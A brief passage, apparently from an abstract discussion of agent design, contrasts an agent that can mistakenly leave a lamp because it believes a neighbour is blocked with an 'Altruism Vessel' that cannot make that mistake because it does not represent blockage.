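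An agent of this kind could also leave because it mistakenly thought its neighbour was blocked, then discover the mistake and go back to the lamp. An Altruism Vessel that leaves for an unblocked neighbour cannot make this mistake, because nothing in it represents whether the neighbour is blocked.
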